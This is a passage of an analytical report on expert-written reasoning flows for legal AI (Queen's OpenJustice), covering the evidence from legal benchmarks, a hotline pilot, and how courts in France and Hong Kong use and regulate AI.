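The six steps cover one question about notice, and a legal system has many more questions to cover. Linna and Linna, who consider combining language models with explicit rules, call defining all the rules and exceptions of a legal system "a monumental undertaking". Regional differences add to the work, since each Canadian province has its own tenancy law. The Swiss team planned to test versions for individual cantons and perhaps municipalities.

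Someone also has to keep the flows current. A step that retrieves the statute can pick up a new notice period automatically, but if the legislature adds an exception, an expert may have to redraw the chart. The National Law Review article suggests that lawyers review and update such reasoning as they do practice notes, and share the parts that are not confidential. The lab's open-source community follows the same idea, and the Swiss team credits lawyers for the flows they write. Sharing flows could work for common problems such as tenancy or dismissal, where many organizations need the same steps, but a court with an unusual procedure would probably have to pay for its own.

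How much work this takes for a lawyer is still an open question, according to Shayanfar and colleagues, who say that some applications may still require familiarity with Colang. Three graduate students with some background in computing rated their confidence that they could fix a faulty reply at an average of 3.3 out of 5. A court clerk who has never programmed would probably be less confident.

### When experts disagree or the facts do not fit

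Two competent experts may write different flows for the same question. Qu, who also studied ways to grade AI-written legal answers, found that two well-supported arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. To address this, the lab's 2023 paper proposes what it calls multiplicity, in which the system offers several legal solutions instead of only the most likely one. OpenJustice could do this by running two flows on the same facts and showing where they diverge.

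That would help a lawyer prepare arguments, but a judge must choose one. If a court adopts a single flow as its standard, it in effect chooses one reading of the law for every case that goes through it. Decisions would become more consistent, but any mistake in the flow would recur across those cases.

A related difficulty is that many statutes use broad terms such as "reasonable" and "fair", which legislatures choose to leave room for judgment. An expert can add a node that prompts the model to decide whether a landlord's delay was reasonable. The chart then shows where the model makes that judgment but does little to control how it does so.

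Other cases fall outside the steps altogether. Ontario lets a tenant who is escaping domestic violence leave on 28 days' notice. If the flow has no question about violence, it will give that tenant the wrong date, even though every step will appear to be in order. CoDial can fall back on the model when a conversation leaves the chart. In testing, about a quarter of all actions came from this fallback, and only about half of those were right. CoDial also follows only one flow at a time. The tenant in the lab's example had an unrepaired flooding problem as well as a question about notice, and a lawyer would want to discuss both.

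### Why a visible step can still be wrong

The code guarantees the order of the steps if it matches the expert's chart, but it may not match. In 96 attempts at translating charts into Colang, GPT-4o produced code with valid syntax 86 per cent of the time. Even code with valid syntax can test the wrong condition, and a syntax check does not catch that. GPT-4o also sometimes connected the arrows wrongly when it converted pictures of charts, and the researchers had to correct these errors by hand.

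The model can also store the wrong fact. In conversations that could combine several kinds of booking, GPT-4o mini had every stored value right at only 28 per cent of turns, compared with 37 per cent for the newer GPT-5 mini. Today's best models would probably do better, but a legal flow may need many more facts than a taxi booking. Such a flow may also be slow, because the program queries the model about every fact again after each message.

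The tenant can catch this kind of error by checking the values on the screen, and can correct the end of the lease if the model has recorded it as March 31 instead of April 30. A node in which the model makes a legal judgment and then explains it is harder to check, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. To address this, the lab displays the steps and lets experts correct them, but both measures depend on someone taking the time to review the steps.

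## Evidence that expert-written steps make legal AI more reliable

When it announced the courts grant, Queen's Law claimed that early pilot studies suggest reasoning flows significantly reduce errors compared with "traditional AI systems", and also improve transparency and users' confidence. It also claimed, based on the lab's own recent research, that small open-weight models with structured legal reasoning can match frontier models cheaply, and sometimes beat them.

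The announcement cites no study for either claim, and searches by author and topic found none. The lab may have unpublished results. Similar statements appear elsewhere, also without numbers. Queen's Law refers to "early benchmarking" in its account of a project with Pro Bono Ontario, and the National Law Review article refers to early evidence that explicit steps reduce hallucination and sycophancy. The lab's CoDial paper gives figures, but not for legal tasks.

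Without the studies, it is hard to know what "significantly" means. A fall from 20 errors per hundred answers to five would matter much more to a court than a fall from four to three. Retrieval may also explain much of the improvement if the flow could look up statutes and the "traditional" system was a chatbot with no access to legal documents.

### The lab's 2024 test

The lab has published one test of AI on legal questions, but it did not involve flows. Bhambhoria and colleagues built a dataset called LegalQA from more than 2,000 Reddit questions like the tenant's. Law students wrote the reference answers, with a target length of 200 to 300 characters. The researchers also took the 200 most popular questions from Law Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and treated the top-voted reply to each as correct. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, which they considered the best general model at the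 time, and Mixtral 8x7B, a leading open-weight model, on these questions.

GPT-4 also graded the answers, comparing each with the reference and choosing one of five labels: the answer agreed with the reference but contained less, agreed but contained more, had the same details, disagreed, or could not be compared. On LegalQA, under 5 per cent of GPT-4's answers were graded as factually wrong, while Mixtral did much worse.

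This is a weak measure of legal accuracy. A model that grades its own answers may repeat its mistakes. The reference answers are also so short that the grader might miss a false statement by GPT-4 on a point the student never mentioned. Some reference answers are faulty, like the tenancy answer that cites a page about pet custody.

The law students who preferred the human answers to GPT-4's evidently knew which were which, because their comments refer to "the human answer" and "GPT-4". This may have influenced their preference.

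The numbers Bhambhoria and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that GPT-4's performance drops on more complex legal reasoning, and they describe both sets of questions as relatively simple. LegalQA would also be a poor test of flows now. If a model from 2023 already had an error rate below 5 per cent by this measure, a flow could improve on it by less than five percentage points.

### What expert steps add

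The closest public test of the lab's idea comes from China. In *LEGO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave expert help to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 723 questions from the civil-law part of China's national judicial exam. A question can have several correct options, and the model scored only if it chose exactly the right set.

Legal experts spent seven months mapping how articles of the Chinese Civil Code depend on one another, for instance when one is an exception to another. Software used the map to choose articles for each question. The experts also helped refine a set of reasoning instructions, which required the model to state the governing rules and how they relate, then the relevant facts, and then judge every option. Eleven further instructions targeted common mistakes, such as treating a clause that limits a rule as a reason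 to declare a contract invalid.

Qwen3-8B got 25.5 per cent of the questions right without help and 40.5 per cent with both parts. To separate the effects, Chen and colleagues compared the expert instructions with an ordinary request to think step by step, while changing how the model got its articles:

| Source of the articles | Ordinary step-by-step request | Expert instructions | Gain in points |
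|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 34.3% | 35.8% | 1.5 |
| G-Retriever, an existing graph-based search method | 33.8% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| The experts' map | 35.6% | 40.5% | 5.0 |
| The correct articles, supplied directly | 34.7% | 41.2% | 6.5 |

The expert instructions helped in every row, most of all when the model was given the correct articles of law. With ordinary retrieval, the instructions led the model to answer about 11 more of the 723 questions correctly. Even with the correct articles and the instructions, it got nearly 59 per cent of the questions wrong.

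The content of the instructions seems to matter more than whether they have headings. Chen and colleagues also tried the four-part IRAC structure that lawyers learn. With ordinary retrieval, it scored 32.2 per cent, two points below a plain request to reason step by step.

This evidence supports the lab's first claim, but it has limits. The experts improved the instructions by studying the model's errors. If those errors came from the test questions, the 40.5 per cent makes the instructions look more effective than they are. (Chen and colleagues built the map independently of the questions.) The checks covered only the final answers, so they don't show whether the analysis behind a right answer was correct. The model also wrote each analysis in one pass, whereas in a reasoning flow a program controls the order of the steps, which could make the results better or worse.

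Generic reasoning steps can make legal AI less accurate. Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, ran 405 experiments, covering every combination of nine models, five prompting methods, three sets of legal questions and three random samples of each set. One prompt told the model to identify the key legal concepts, relate them to the question, consider the relevant principles and then answer. This prompt raised average accuracy from 57.0 to 65.5 per cent on questions about whether a contract supports a given statement, but lowered it from 53.7 to 37.7 per cent when the models had to choose the correct summary of what a cited case decided.

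Vaddi suspects that many models stopped following the required answer format while reasoning. The 512-token limit (a token is a word or part of one) may also have cut off some answers. If format was the problem, a flow could avoid it by breaking the task into small questions. The effect also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19 points on the same case questions where seven of the other eight models lost points. Showing the models three solved examples was the most reliable of the five methods overall, and it takes a lawyer much less time than drawing a flow.

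### A list of legal tests or a plan for the case

A European experiment shows how much the detail of the guidance matters. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, asked models to predict and justify 13 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly. They gave the models increasing amounts of legal doctrine and compared the results with what the court had decided. The averages below cover seven set-ups, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and two reasoning settings of GPT-5:

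| What the model received | Correct outcomes | Answer quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the facts | 72.9% | 0.64 |
| The facts and the court's four-stage legal test | 74.9% | 0.64 |
| The facts and relevant passages from the court's guide | 80.2% | 0.68 |
| The facts and material from a map of the doctrine | 87.2% | 0.71 |
| The facts, the passages and the map material, unmerged | 90.1% | 0.71 |
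| The facts and a plan that merged both for the case | 95.6% | 0.78 |

Language models did most of the quality grading. The scores reported here are the paper's answer scores, which are safer to use than its main "composite" score. By the paper's formula, the composite should equal the answer score when a model retrieves nothing, but in the paper's tables it is a quarter lower. This makes retrieval look more useful than it was.

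Listing the four stages of the legal test raised accuracy by only two points, which could easily be chance. The models had probably already learned the test in training, since it is a standard part of human-rights law. The plan for the individual case raised accuracy by 22.7 points. It set out the questions that would probably decide the case, the precedents to consider and the evidence available, and left the conclusion to the model.

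That result supports using detailed steps, but it complicates the argument for having lawyers write them, because GPT-5 wrote the plans from doctrine that the court had already organized. If that works in other areas of law, a court could have a model draft the steps for each case and an expert check them. This would be cheaper than having an expert draw every flow, although the expert would have to check a new plan each time.

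The size of the gain is much less certain than the table suggests. Engel and colleagues report 4,914 observations, but these are repeated runs and gradings of the same 13 cases, so one case can change a single model's score by almost eight percentage points. When given passages from the court's guide, GPT-5 at its higher reasoning setting fell from 85 to 54 per cent, while GPT-4o rose from 77 to 100 per cent with the same kind of help.

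The models may also have been exposed to the answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 finished training before the court ruled on the 13 cases, but GPT-5, which wrote the plans, may have finished later. The court's guide dates from 2025, so it may discuss some of these cases. The plans were supposed to contain no predictions, but their choice of precedents and decisive questions could still point a model towards the right result.

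### Can a small model match a frontier model?

Chen and colleagues' full system scored 40.5 per cent, compared with 40.0 for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model, and 37.5 for GPT-5. The differences are too small to be statistically significant, so "comparable" describes the scores fairly. But the comparison was uneven, because the small model had the relevant articles and the expert instructions while the large models relied on their training. When the paper appeared in September 2026, GPT-5 had also been out for about a year and DeepSeek-V3 for nearly two, and neither was still a frontier model.

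The European experiment suggests that courts should give large models the same help. With a plan for the case, the answer quality of GPT-5 at its higher reasoning setting rose from 0.75 to 0.86. GPT-4o scored 0.70 with a plan, which is lower than GPT-5's score without one, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.80. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so its result supports the case for open-weight models, but it is far too large to count as a small model.

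Another way to improve a small model is to train it on legal reasoning. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on a large collection of legal and general text, then on step-by-step analyses that an AI pipeline produced from legal documents. Finally, they rewarded the models for good answers on increasingly difficult tasks. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 71.2 on LexEval, a broad Chinese legal benchmark, against 71.8 for GPT-5. On JEC-QA, which draws on China's national legal exam, it scored 62.4 against GPT-5's 59.4.

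GPT-5 was a strong model to compare against when the paper came out in February 2026, though newer models had already surpassed it. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, had the best overall scores on both benchmarks.

Training on worked analyses accounted for only part of the improvement. On JEC-QA, the standard 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 44.6. Training on the analyses alone raised the score to 52.6, adding the legal text before the analyses raised it to 56.4, and the final stage brought it to 62.4. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did slightly worse than its standard version when trained only on the analyses, but improved once it had learned more law. This fits the pattern in the Chinese exam results above that the steps help more when the model has the law it needs.

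LegalOne lost its lead over GPT-5 when Chen and colleagues tested both models on their own exam questions, scoring 30.3 per cent to GPT-5's 37.5. The questions and settings differed, so the first result was not necessarily wrong. But the reversal is a reason for courts to be cautious when a claim that a small model equals a frontier model rests on one or two benchmarks.

Specialized models also become outdated quickly. In November 2026, *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reported that legal models built on outdated general ones performed relatively poorly overall. A new model based on Qwen3-8B did much better, scoring 0.689 on the paper's measure of legal knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best general model tested on that measure, scored 0.644, but Gemini 3 was about a year old by then and Google had moved on to Gemini 4. This finding favours the lab's decision to keep a lawyer's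 steps separate from the model.

Vaddi's comparison is often closer to what a small court might buy, but it provides little evidence about frontier models. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-A3B, has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion for each token. Its average accuracy was 46.5 per cent, against 47.2 for GPT-4o mini, a difference that could be due to chance. The two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were inexpensive models from 2024, and neither was a frontier model in March 2026.

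Without special help, small models still tend to do worse than larger ones on harder legal work. On the open questions in *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark made from 340 law exams, GPT-5 had the highest average score, 70.2, and small models generally had the lowest. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on Thai law. The models averaged 2.45 out of 10 when they had to search the current law themselves, and the best score was only 5.8 even when they were given the correct sections. Most of the remaining difficulty was in applying the law to the facts, which a reasoning flow should help with, but nobody appears to have tried one on these questions.

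An open-weight model can cost more to run than a commercial one. In Vaddi's experiments, Qwen3-A3B cost US$9.56 to run through a cloud service, about 64 per cent more than the US$5.84 cost of running GPT-4o mini on the same tasks, though the two performed about equally well. Qwen3-A3B would probably be much cheaper than a frontier model, and a court that already owns suitable machines would have different costs. A flow also raises the cost because it calls the model repeatedly.

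### The trial on Ontario's legal hotline

A better test of OpenJustice may come from Pro Bono Ontario, a charity that gives free legal advice by telephone. The Law Foundation of Ontario granted $467,000 for a two-year pilot on housing law, which the Conflict Analytics Lab is running with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. The charity's hotline receives close to 30,000 calls a year, on housing and other subjects. According to Queen's Law, legal-aid organizations turn away half the people who approach them.

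The planned tool transcribes the call as it happens, and OpenJustice uses the transcript to suggest questions, precedents and other information to the lawyer. The tool should also sort incoming cases, answer common questions and draft documents. The lawyer stays on the line and decides what to tell the caller, so bad suggestions are not automatically passed on.

Harvard's lab will lead the evaluation, which includes randomized controlled trials, where the tool is assigned at random so that the groups should otherwise be similar. The researchers plan to measure whether lawyers work faster without giving worse advice. They will also compare the accuracy of OpenJustice's output with that of human advice, and check whether the tool works equally well for different demographic groups. The outcomes Queen's Law lists do not include what happens to callers afterwards, such as whether they avoid eviction.

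Queen's Law did not report any results from the hotline when it announced the courts grant in July 2026. It mentioned "early pilot studies", which could include this one, but did not say whether they do.

If the researchers randomize by call, each lawyer will take some calls with the tool and some without it. A lawyer who has seen the tool's questions about a tenant's lease ten times will probably start asking them without it, which will make the tool look less useful than it is. Randomizing by lawyer avoids this problem, but a charity may have too few lawyers for a precise result.

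*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, reports a completed trial of this type. Upper-year law students did six legal tasks with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made the students more productive on most tasks. Students with o1-preview produced some hallucinations, while those with Vincent, which retrieves legal sources, produced roughly as many as students without AI.

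That trial gives good reason to expect that AI can help lawyers even without flows, but it also makes the hotline trial harder to interpret. If lawyers with OpenJustice do better than lawyers with nothing, the improvement may come from the language model, the retrieved documents or the automatic transcript rather than the flows. The hotline trial has the advantage of real callers, who leave out important facts and ask about several problems at once, whereas the students worked on set assignments.

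Another of the lab's projects could help separate these effects. With money from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, the lab plans to work with legal-aid groups to compare OpenJustice with general AI such as GPT, according to Queen's Law. The comparison will be most useful if both systems use the same model. If OpenJustice uses a newer one, nobody will be able to tell how much of the difference came from the flow.

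### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would run the same model on the same cases with and without a flow, giving it access to the same statutes and judgments each time. A third run, with the expert's steps pasted into the prompt, would show whether enforcing the steps with a program works better than just providing them, and so whether the program is worth building.

The test cases should be new to both the model and the person who wrote the flow. For tenancy, researchers could use disputes that a tribunal decided after the model's training ended, and remove those decisions from the documents the model can search. They should include cases that do not fit the flow neatly, like that of the tenant escaping violence, because a test limited to cases the expert had in mind would miss one of the main risks.

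Experienced lawyers should grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. An answer from a flow may have a recognizable layout, so the researchers could put every answer into the same format before grading and assess the visible steps separately. The graders should check the legal conclusion and read the cited sources.

The test also needs to be fairly large. Suppose a flow cut errors from one query in six, near the low end of the Stanford results, to one in nine. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 600 graded answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. They would need fewer if both versions answered the same questions, but 13 cases would not be enough.

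To test the claim about small models, researchers would also have to give a current frontier model the same documents and flow. If the small model came close to the frontier model's accuracy, a court might reasonably accept the slightly lower accuracy in return for keeping its files on its own machines. The cost comparison should include the hours lawyers spend writing and updating the steps. In the Chinese study, the experts' map took seven months and covered a single civil code.

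## How the partner courts in France and Hong Kong use AI

The Cour de cassation, the project's French partner, was using AI before the Conflict Analytics Lab launched OpenJustice in 2023. Ten developers, data scientists and other technical staff work in an innovation lab inside its research department. *Cour de cassation et intelligence artificielle* (Cour de cassation, 2025), written by a working group of judges, registry staff and data scientists, describes their work. By April 2025 the court had two systems in use and was developing a third to look for conflicting rulings.

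The Hong Kong Judiciary gave its judges rules on generative AI in July 2024, but the technology it has shown legislators is mostly for managing cases and running hearings.

### Removing names and sorting appeals

French law requires courts to publish all their decisions online for free. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, expects the rollout to finish at the end of 2027. The Cour de cassation publishes the decisions of the civil and criminal courts. Its database, Judilibre, held more than a million decisions in early 2025, and the court expected to add nearly a million more each year from December 2025. Before a decision goes online, the court has to hide names, addresses, number plates and other details that could identify people.

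Since 2019 a model has done most of this by marking the passages to hide in each decision. A team of 20 annotators reads and corrects some of the decisions. The data scientists regularly retrain the model and have also built a language model from nearly two million French rulings to improve its results. The version introduced in 2024 includes another model that estimates whether the result is reliable and flags doubtful decisions for a person to read.

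The working group calls the tool very effective but gives no error rate. The important figure would be how many names it misses without raising a flag, because those names go online unless an annotator happens to read the decision.

The sorting tool dates from 2020. In civil cases, specialist lawyers file a statement of the legal complaints against the decision under appeal. Staff used to read each statement and choose among nearly 200 subject codes to send it to the right chamber. A data scientist and the court's judges built a model for this in two months, using tens of thousands of statements that staff had sorted over 15 years. The model now sorts the statements first, and specialists attached to each chamber check the results and make corrections that help improve it.

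The model's success rate is above 90 per cent. A mistake does little harm, since a specialist sees the file next and can send it elsewhere. Connecting the model to the court's case-management system took a year, six times as long as building the model. Queen's hopes to test one platform with several courts, so it could face similar delays at each.

### Looking for conflicting rulings

The third system addresses what Queen's calls doctrinal drift. The Cour de cassation has five civil chambers and a criminal one, and two chambers may interpret the same article of law differently. In July 2019 the court won support for Divergences, a project to find such conflicts with help from Inria, France's national research institute for computer science.

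The researchers first had to find rulings on the same legal question in a collection of more than 79,000 published rulings and 850,000 others. Court staff already give each published ruling a chain of keywords that runs from the general subject to the specific point. One algorithm learned to write these chains, with a success rate of 75 per cent. Another used them to match related rulings, with a success rate of 35 per cent.

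The working group does not explain how it measured success. The 35 per cent may understate how well the software works if it had to find exactly the rulings that a lawyer had linked. Even so, it is too low to find conflicts reliably, because the software can only compare rulings it has already matched. The court's team has since worked on models that summarize rulings. The group reports good recent results for both summaries and matching, but gives no new figures.

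Elsewhere in its report, the group rejects publishing automatic summaries because generative AI is not precise or reliable enough. Both positions can be right, since a rough summary may be good enough to find a similar case but not to publish under the court's name.

The group thought that in the short or medium term the court could have a tool for spotting conflicts between its own rulings, because they follow a uniform format. Lower-court decisions vary much more in layout and subject, so comparing them would take lawyers and data scientists more work. Queen's hopes to help busy courts with many similar cases, and most of those are lower courts.

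### An invented example

In this invented example, a law requires people to tell their insurer about a burglary promptly. Two chambers of an appeal court have each decided 20 disputes in which the customer reported late and the insurer refused to pay. Customers won 15 cases (75 per cent) in Chamber A and seven (35 per cent) in Chamber B. A program that compared only outcomes would report a serious conflict between the chambers.

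The next step is to divide the cases by the facts that could explain the difference. Here, the judges asked whether the delay had harmed the insurer, for instance because the customer had already replaced the broken door:

| | Customers who won in Chamber A | Customers who won in Chamber B |
|---|---|---|
| The delay did no harm | 14 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| The delay harmed the insurer | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
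| All cases | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Most of the gap came from the mix of cases. Chamber B heard far more disputes in which the delay did harm, and customers won 20 per cent of those in both chambers. If each chamber had heard equal numbers of both kinds and kept its own win rate for each, customers would have won about 57 per cent of the time in Chamber A and 50 per cent in Chamber B. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

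The chambers may still conflict, but finding out requires reading the rulings. Each chamber ruled against one customer whose delay had done no harm. In Chamber A, the customer had lied about the date of the burglary, which is a difference of fact. In Chamber B, the judges wrote that late notice ends the insurer's duty to pay whether or not it did harm. This contradicts the rule that Chamber A applied in 14 cases. The contradiction changed only one result, so it barely affected the win rates, and most of the gap between them did not come from a conflict over the law.

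The program should also check the dates. If Chamber B's strict ruling is recent and later rulings follow it, the court may have changed the law on purpose. When the Cour de cassation publishes a ruling in its official bulletin, the notes can mark it as a break with earlier case law. Software could use those notes to identify and exclude deliberate changes. For the many more rulings outside the bulletin, it would have to rely on the text.

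### What ten years of French rulings provide

Drawing up such a table from real judgments takes a lot of preparation. In *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) did part of that work for 86,464 rulings that the court's civil chambers issued between 2016 and 2025.

An appeal usually makes several legal complaints, called grounds, and the court answers each one. In 38.8 per cent of the rulings that overturned a decision, the court accepted at least one ground and rejected another. A program that recorded one outcome per ruling would therefore often compare the wrong things. Floro and colleagues paired each ground with the court's answer, which gave them 121,536 pairs. For each pair, they recorded whether the ground succeeded, what kind of error the court found and which articles of law it cited.

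Hand-written rules identified the kind of error or reason for rejection by searching for the court's standard phrases, such as the one stating that the court of appeal "violated the above-cited text". Two annotators with legal training checked these classifications on 400 grounds. The rules agreed with their final labels on 90.5 per cent of accepted grounds and 91.5 per cent of rejected ones. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model given the annotators' instructions but no worked examples, agreed on 87.3 and 88.5 per cent respectively.

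The rules work well because the French court uses standard phrases. Canadian judges write much more freely, so a list of such phrases would miss a lot in their rulings. The language model's score may be the more encouraging result for Queen's, although it also comes from formulaic French rulings.

A 2016 reform renumbered much of the French Civil Code. The old article 1382, for example, became article 1240. Floro and colleagues matched old numbers to new ones where they could. Without that step, software would treat one rule as two and miss any conflict between rulings from before and after the reform.

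Their figures can suggest where to look for drift, but they don't establish it. The court cited the Labour Code article on proving workplace harassment in 324 of its answers, and the ground succeeded in 46 per cent of them. The results were probably mixed because some lower courts had applied the article correctly and others had not, rather than because the court was inconsistent. To find drift, a researcher would need to know what the court held about proof and which facts the lower court had found, but the dataset's labels don't cover either.

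The court also explains less than it used to. It can reject a ground by declaring that no specific reasons are needed, and the share of rejected grounds it handled this way rose from 46.4 per cent in 2016 to 73.1 per cent in 2024. Floro and colleagues link the rise to a policy, set out by the court in 2020, of giving reasons for rejections only in cases that matter for the development of the law. This may be a sensible use of judges' time, but it leaves software no reasoning to compare, so the software would probably miss it if two chambers began to treat the same complaint differently in these short rejections.

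### Limits in French and European law

Floro and colleagues report their statistics by chamber rather than by judge because French law bans profiling judges. Since March 2019, article L. 111-13 of the Code of Judicial Organization has prohibited anyone from reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

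In France, the project's consistency tools could compare courts or chambers but not named judges. Even comparing courts or chambers may be sensitive in a small court where one judge hears every case of one type. The ban on comparing named judges protects them from pressure and makes it harder for lawyers to shop for a favourable one. It also prevents researchers from testing whether a case's result depends on the judge, which is one of the most direct tests of equal treatment.

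The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a particular case. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, give users information about it and register it. These duties apply even if the code is open source. The Cour de cassation expects to be the provider of the tools it builds. In a pilot of OpenJustice, the court and Queen's would have to settle which of them is the provider.

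The act makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk of harm and do not materially influence decisions. It gives removing names from judgments as one example of purely administrative work. Another exception covers software that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

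A tool that compares finished rulings fits that exception well, but it fits badly if it alerts judges to other judges' differing decisions while they are still writing their own. OpenJustice is supposed to help with both drafting and consistency, so some parts of the platform could be high-risk and others not.

The French working group's provisional view was that generative drafting tools and statistical tools that analyse case outcomes would be high-risk, while transcription, translation and ordinary legal search would not. It did not apply this view consistently. It rated a tool that would show typical awards in disputes over money as minimal-risk and outside the act, while warning that the figures could influence judges. A regulator could well classify such a tool as high-risk.

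The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for this category. Suzanne Lequette discusses the proposal in the French legal journal Gazette du Palais (2026). Both dates fall before the project ends in about 2031, so the postponement could help an early pilot in France but not the finished platform.

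### Hong Kong's guidelines and trials

The Hong Kong Judiciary issued its first guidelines on generative AI in July 2024. They apply to judges, judicial officers and support staff, according to *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by the Hong Kong Judiciary* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise. According to Leung's *The Hong Kong Judiciary Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a post on a university law library's blog, the first of the seven principles is "No delegation of judicial functions", and the second is that users should understand the technology's limitations and check what it produces.

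The guidelines allow judges to use AI if they do so prudently and responsibly. The Judiciary still cited them in a paper to legislators in April 2026, according to MLex's *Hong Kong's judiciary to consult legal profession on AI guidelines* (2026), so it had probably not replaced them by then.

The ban on delegation clearly allows a judge to have AI tidy up a speech and clearly forbids letting it decide who wins a case. The drafting tool that Queen's plans falls in between, because it would supply the structure of the reasoning and some of the text. Whether using it counts as delegation would depend on whether the judge works through each step or just approves the result.

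Most of the Hong Kong Judiciary's own technology supports hearings. *Latest Developments of the Judiciary's Use of Technology in Court Operations* (2025), its paper for legislators, lists an electronic case-management system and remote hearings among the main developments. In June 2026 the Judiciary also briefed 15 legislators on voice-to-text technology, electronic document bundles and the display of digital evidence in court, according to a Hong Kong Government notice (2026).

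Voice-to-text software turns courtroom speech into a written record. The notice gives no accuracy figures. Hong Kong's courts work in Cantonese and English, so the Judiciary would need to measure errors in each language separately. It should also count the errors that change the meaning, because a transcript could be 99 per cent accurate and still drop the word "not" from a witness's answer.

Lawyers and litigants have been waiting for their own rules. The Judiciary planned to consult the legal profession on draft guidelines in the second half of 2026, according to MLex's *Hong Kong drafting AI guidelines for legal sector amid digital push*. In October José-Antonio Maurellet, who chairs the Hong Kong Bar Association, urged it to act quickly. At a legal conference abroad, he had heard that people without lawyers were using AI to write very long pleadings, some of which cited invented cases,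 according to Sing Tao Daily's *毛樂禮倡設AI生成法律文書指引 應對濫用拖慢司法效率危機* (2026). Judges in Canada have made the same complaints.

### Who builds the tools and where the data stays

The French court prefers to write its own software. The working group found that software built in-house is easier to adapt and much cheaper than software built by contractors, and it gives the court more control over its data. The group wants AI to run on the court's own servers or on a secure cloud service that meets European rules on security and location. It also ruled out sending any information from case files to a commercial tool without a full security and legal review.

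These requirements suit open-weight models. They also mean that the computing facility the Conflict Analytics Lab wants to build in Canada would probably be little use to the French court. The lab and the court could share code and reasoning flows, but the case files would have to stay in Europe.

The Hong Kong government's notice does not name the supplier of the voice-to-text system or the place where the recordings are stored. The Judiciary would have to settle both points with Queen's before any pilot that used court recordings or files.

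The two courts take a similar view of how far judges may rely on AI. The French group wants a person involved at every stage of a decision, with AI helping only on specific points, at the judge's request and under the judge's control. It also found that the court's specialist judges did not want help deciding cases. A separate strategy for France's justice ministry, available from the government site Vie publique, proposes a secure AI assistant for all judges but sets aside software that predicts case outcomes.

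The French and Hong Kong courts differ more in the order in which they adopted tools and rules. Hong Kong's judges had general rules for generative AI by mid-2024. In France, the working group was still recommending an internal code of good practice in April 2025, six years after the court built its first tool. The delay did little harm while the court used AI only to hide names and sort files, but a drafting tool would make such a code much more urgent.

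Queen's announcement names both courts as collaborators but does not quote either. The French report shows where the court's interests overlap with the project's. The court's working group considered help with drafting very promising, but also one of the hardest uses of AI legally, ethically and technically. It concluded that the court could not build such a tool alone, and suggested bidding for EU money with other European supreme courts. The group published the report seven weeks before letters of intent were due in Dahan's NSERC round. The court may have seen the Canadian project as another way to share the work.

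A smaller task may suit OpenJustice better. The court's registry prepares about 2,000 orders a year to close appeals that the parties have withdrawn. The orders are simple to prepare when one person has appealed, but take longer when there are several parties. The working group thought that software with explicit rules could draft them cheaply, but that an expert would have to spend a lot of time writing out the rules. Reasoning flows are meant to make this work easier. The task is also narrow enough that the court could check every order while testing the system.

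### Equal treatment and the risk of freezing the law

Queen's University justifies its consistency tools by arguing that courts should treat similar cases alike. Ensuring this is a large part of the job of the Cour de cassation, which must keep the interpretation of the law uniform across France. If two of its chambers interpret an article of law differently, the result of an appeal can depend on which chamber hears it, and the loser has no further appeal in France. Software could help judges find such conflicts, since nobody can read a million new judgments a year.

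The French working group also worried that AI could keep the law from evolving, because its suggestions come from past decisions. The Cour de cassation sometimes has to adapt the law to social, economic or technological change, and the group doubted that AI should handle tasks such as weighing competing values. It had a related concern that commercial tools that estimate awards for personal injury and similar claims may lead judges to treat the usual amount as fixed, even when a case calls for a different one.

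The danger depends largely on who sees the comparison and when. Software can help a supreme court find conflicting rulings, but the judges still have to choose between them, and they may prefer the minority view. In the invented insurance example, 18 customers won after a harmless delay, but that does not prove that the one strict ruling was wrong.

A busy trial judge is in a weaker position. If judges see on screen that 90 per cent of similar cases went the other way, many will probably follow the majority more often than the law requires. The next set of data will then show even more agreement, making the figure look more convincing. Higher courts will also see fewer of the unusual decisions that sometimes lead them to improve the law.

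A court could reduce this risk by showing judges the comparison only after they have written a reasoned draft, which would also fit the AI Act's exception better. The tool could list well-argued minority rulings beside the majority's. The court could also record how often its judges depart from the majority before and after they get the tool. If that rate fell sharply, the court would have reason to look closely at the cases, because judges might be making fewer mistakes or might have stopped raising good objections.

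## What Canadian judges may use AI for, and the planned drafting tool

A main part of the Queen's project is drafting help, which the French working group thought its court could not build alone. Queen's Law wants its templates to let judges "generate structured, standardized reasoning while preserving legal nuance". Guidelines for Canadian judges forbid them to delegate their decisions, so it matters how much of the reasoning the software would supply.

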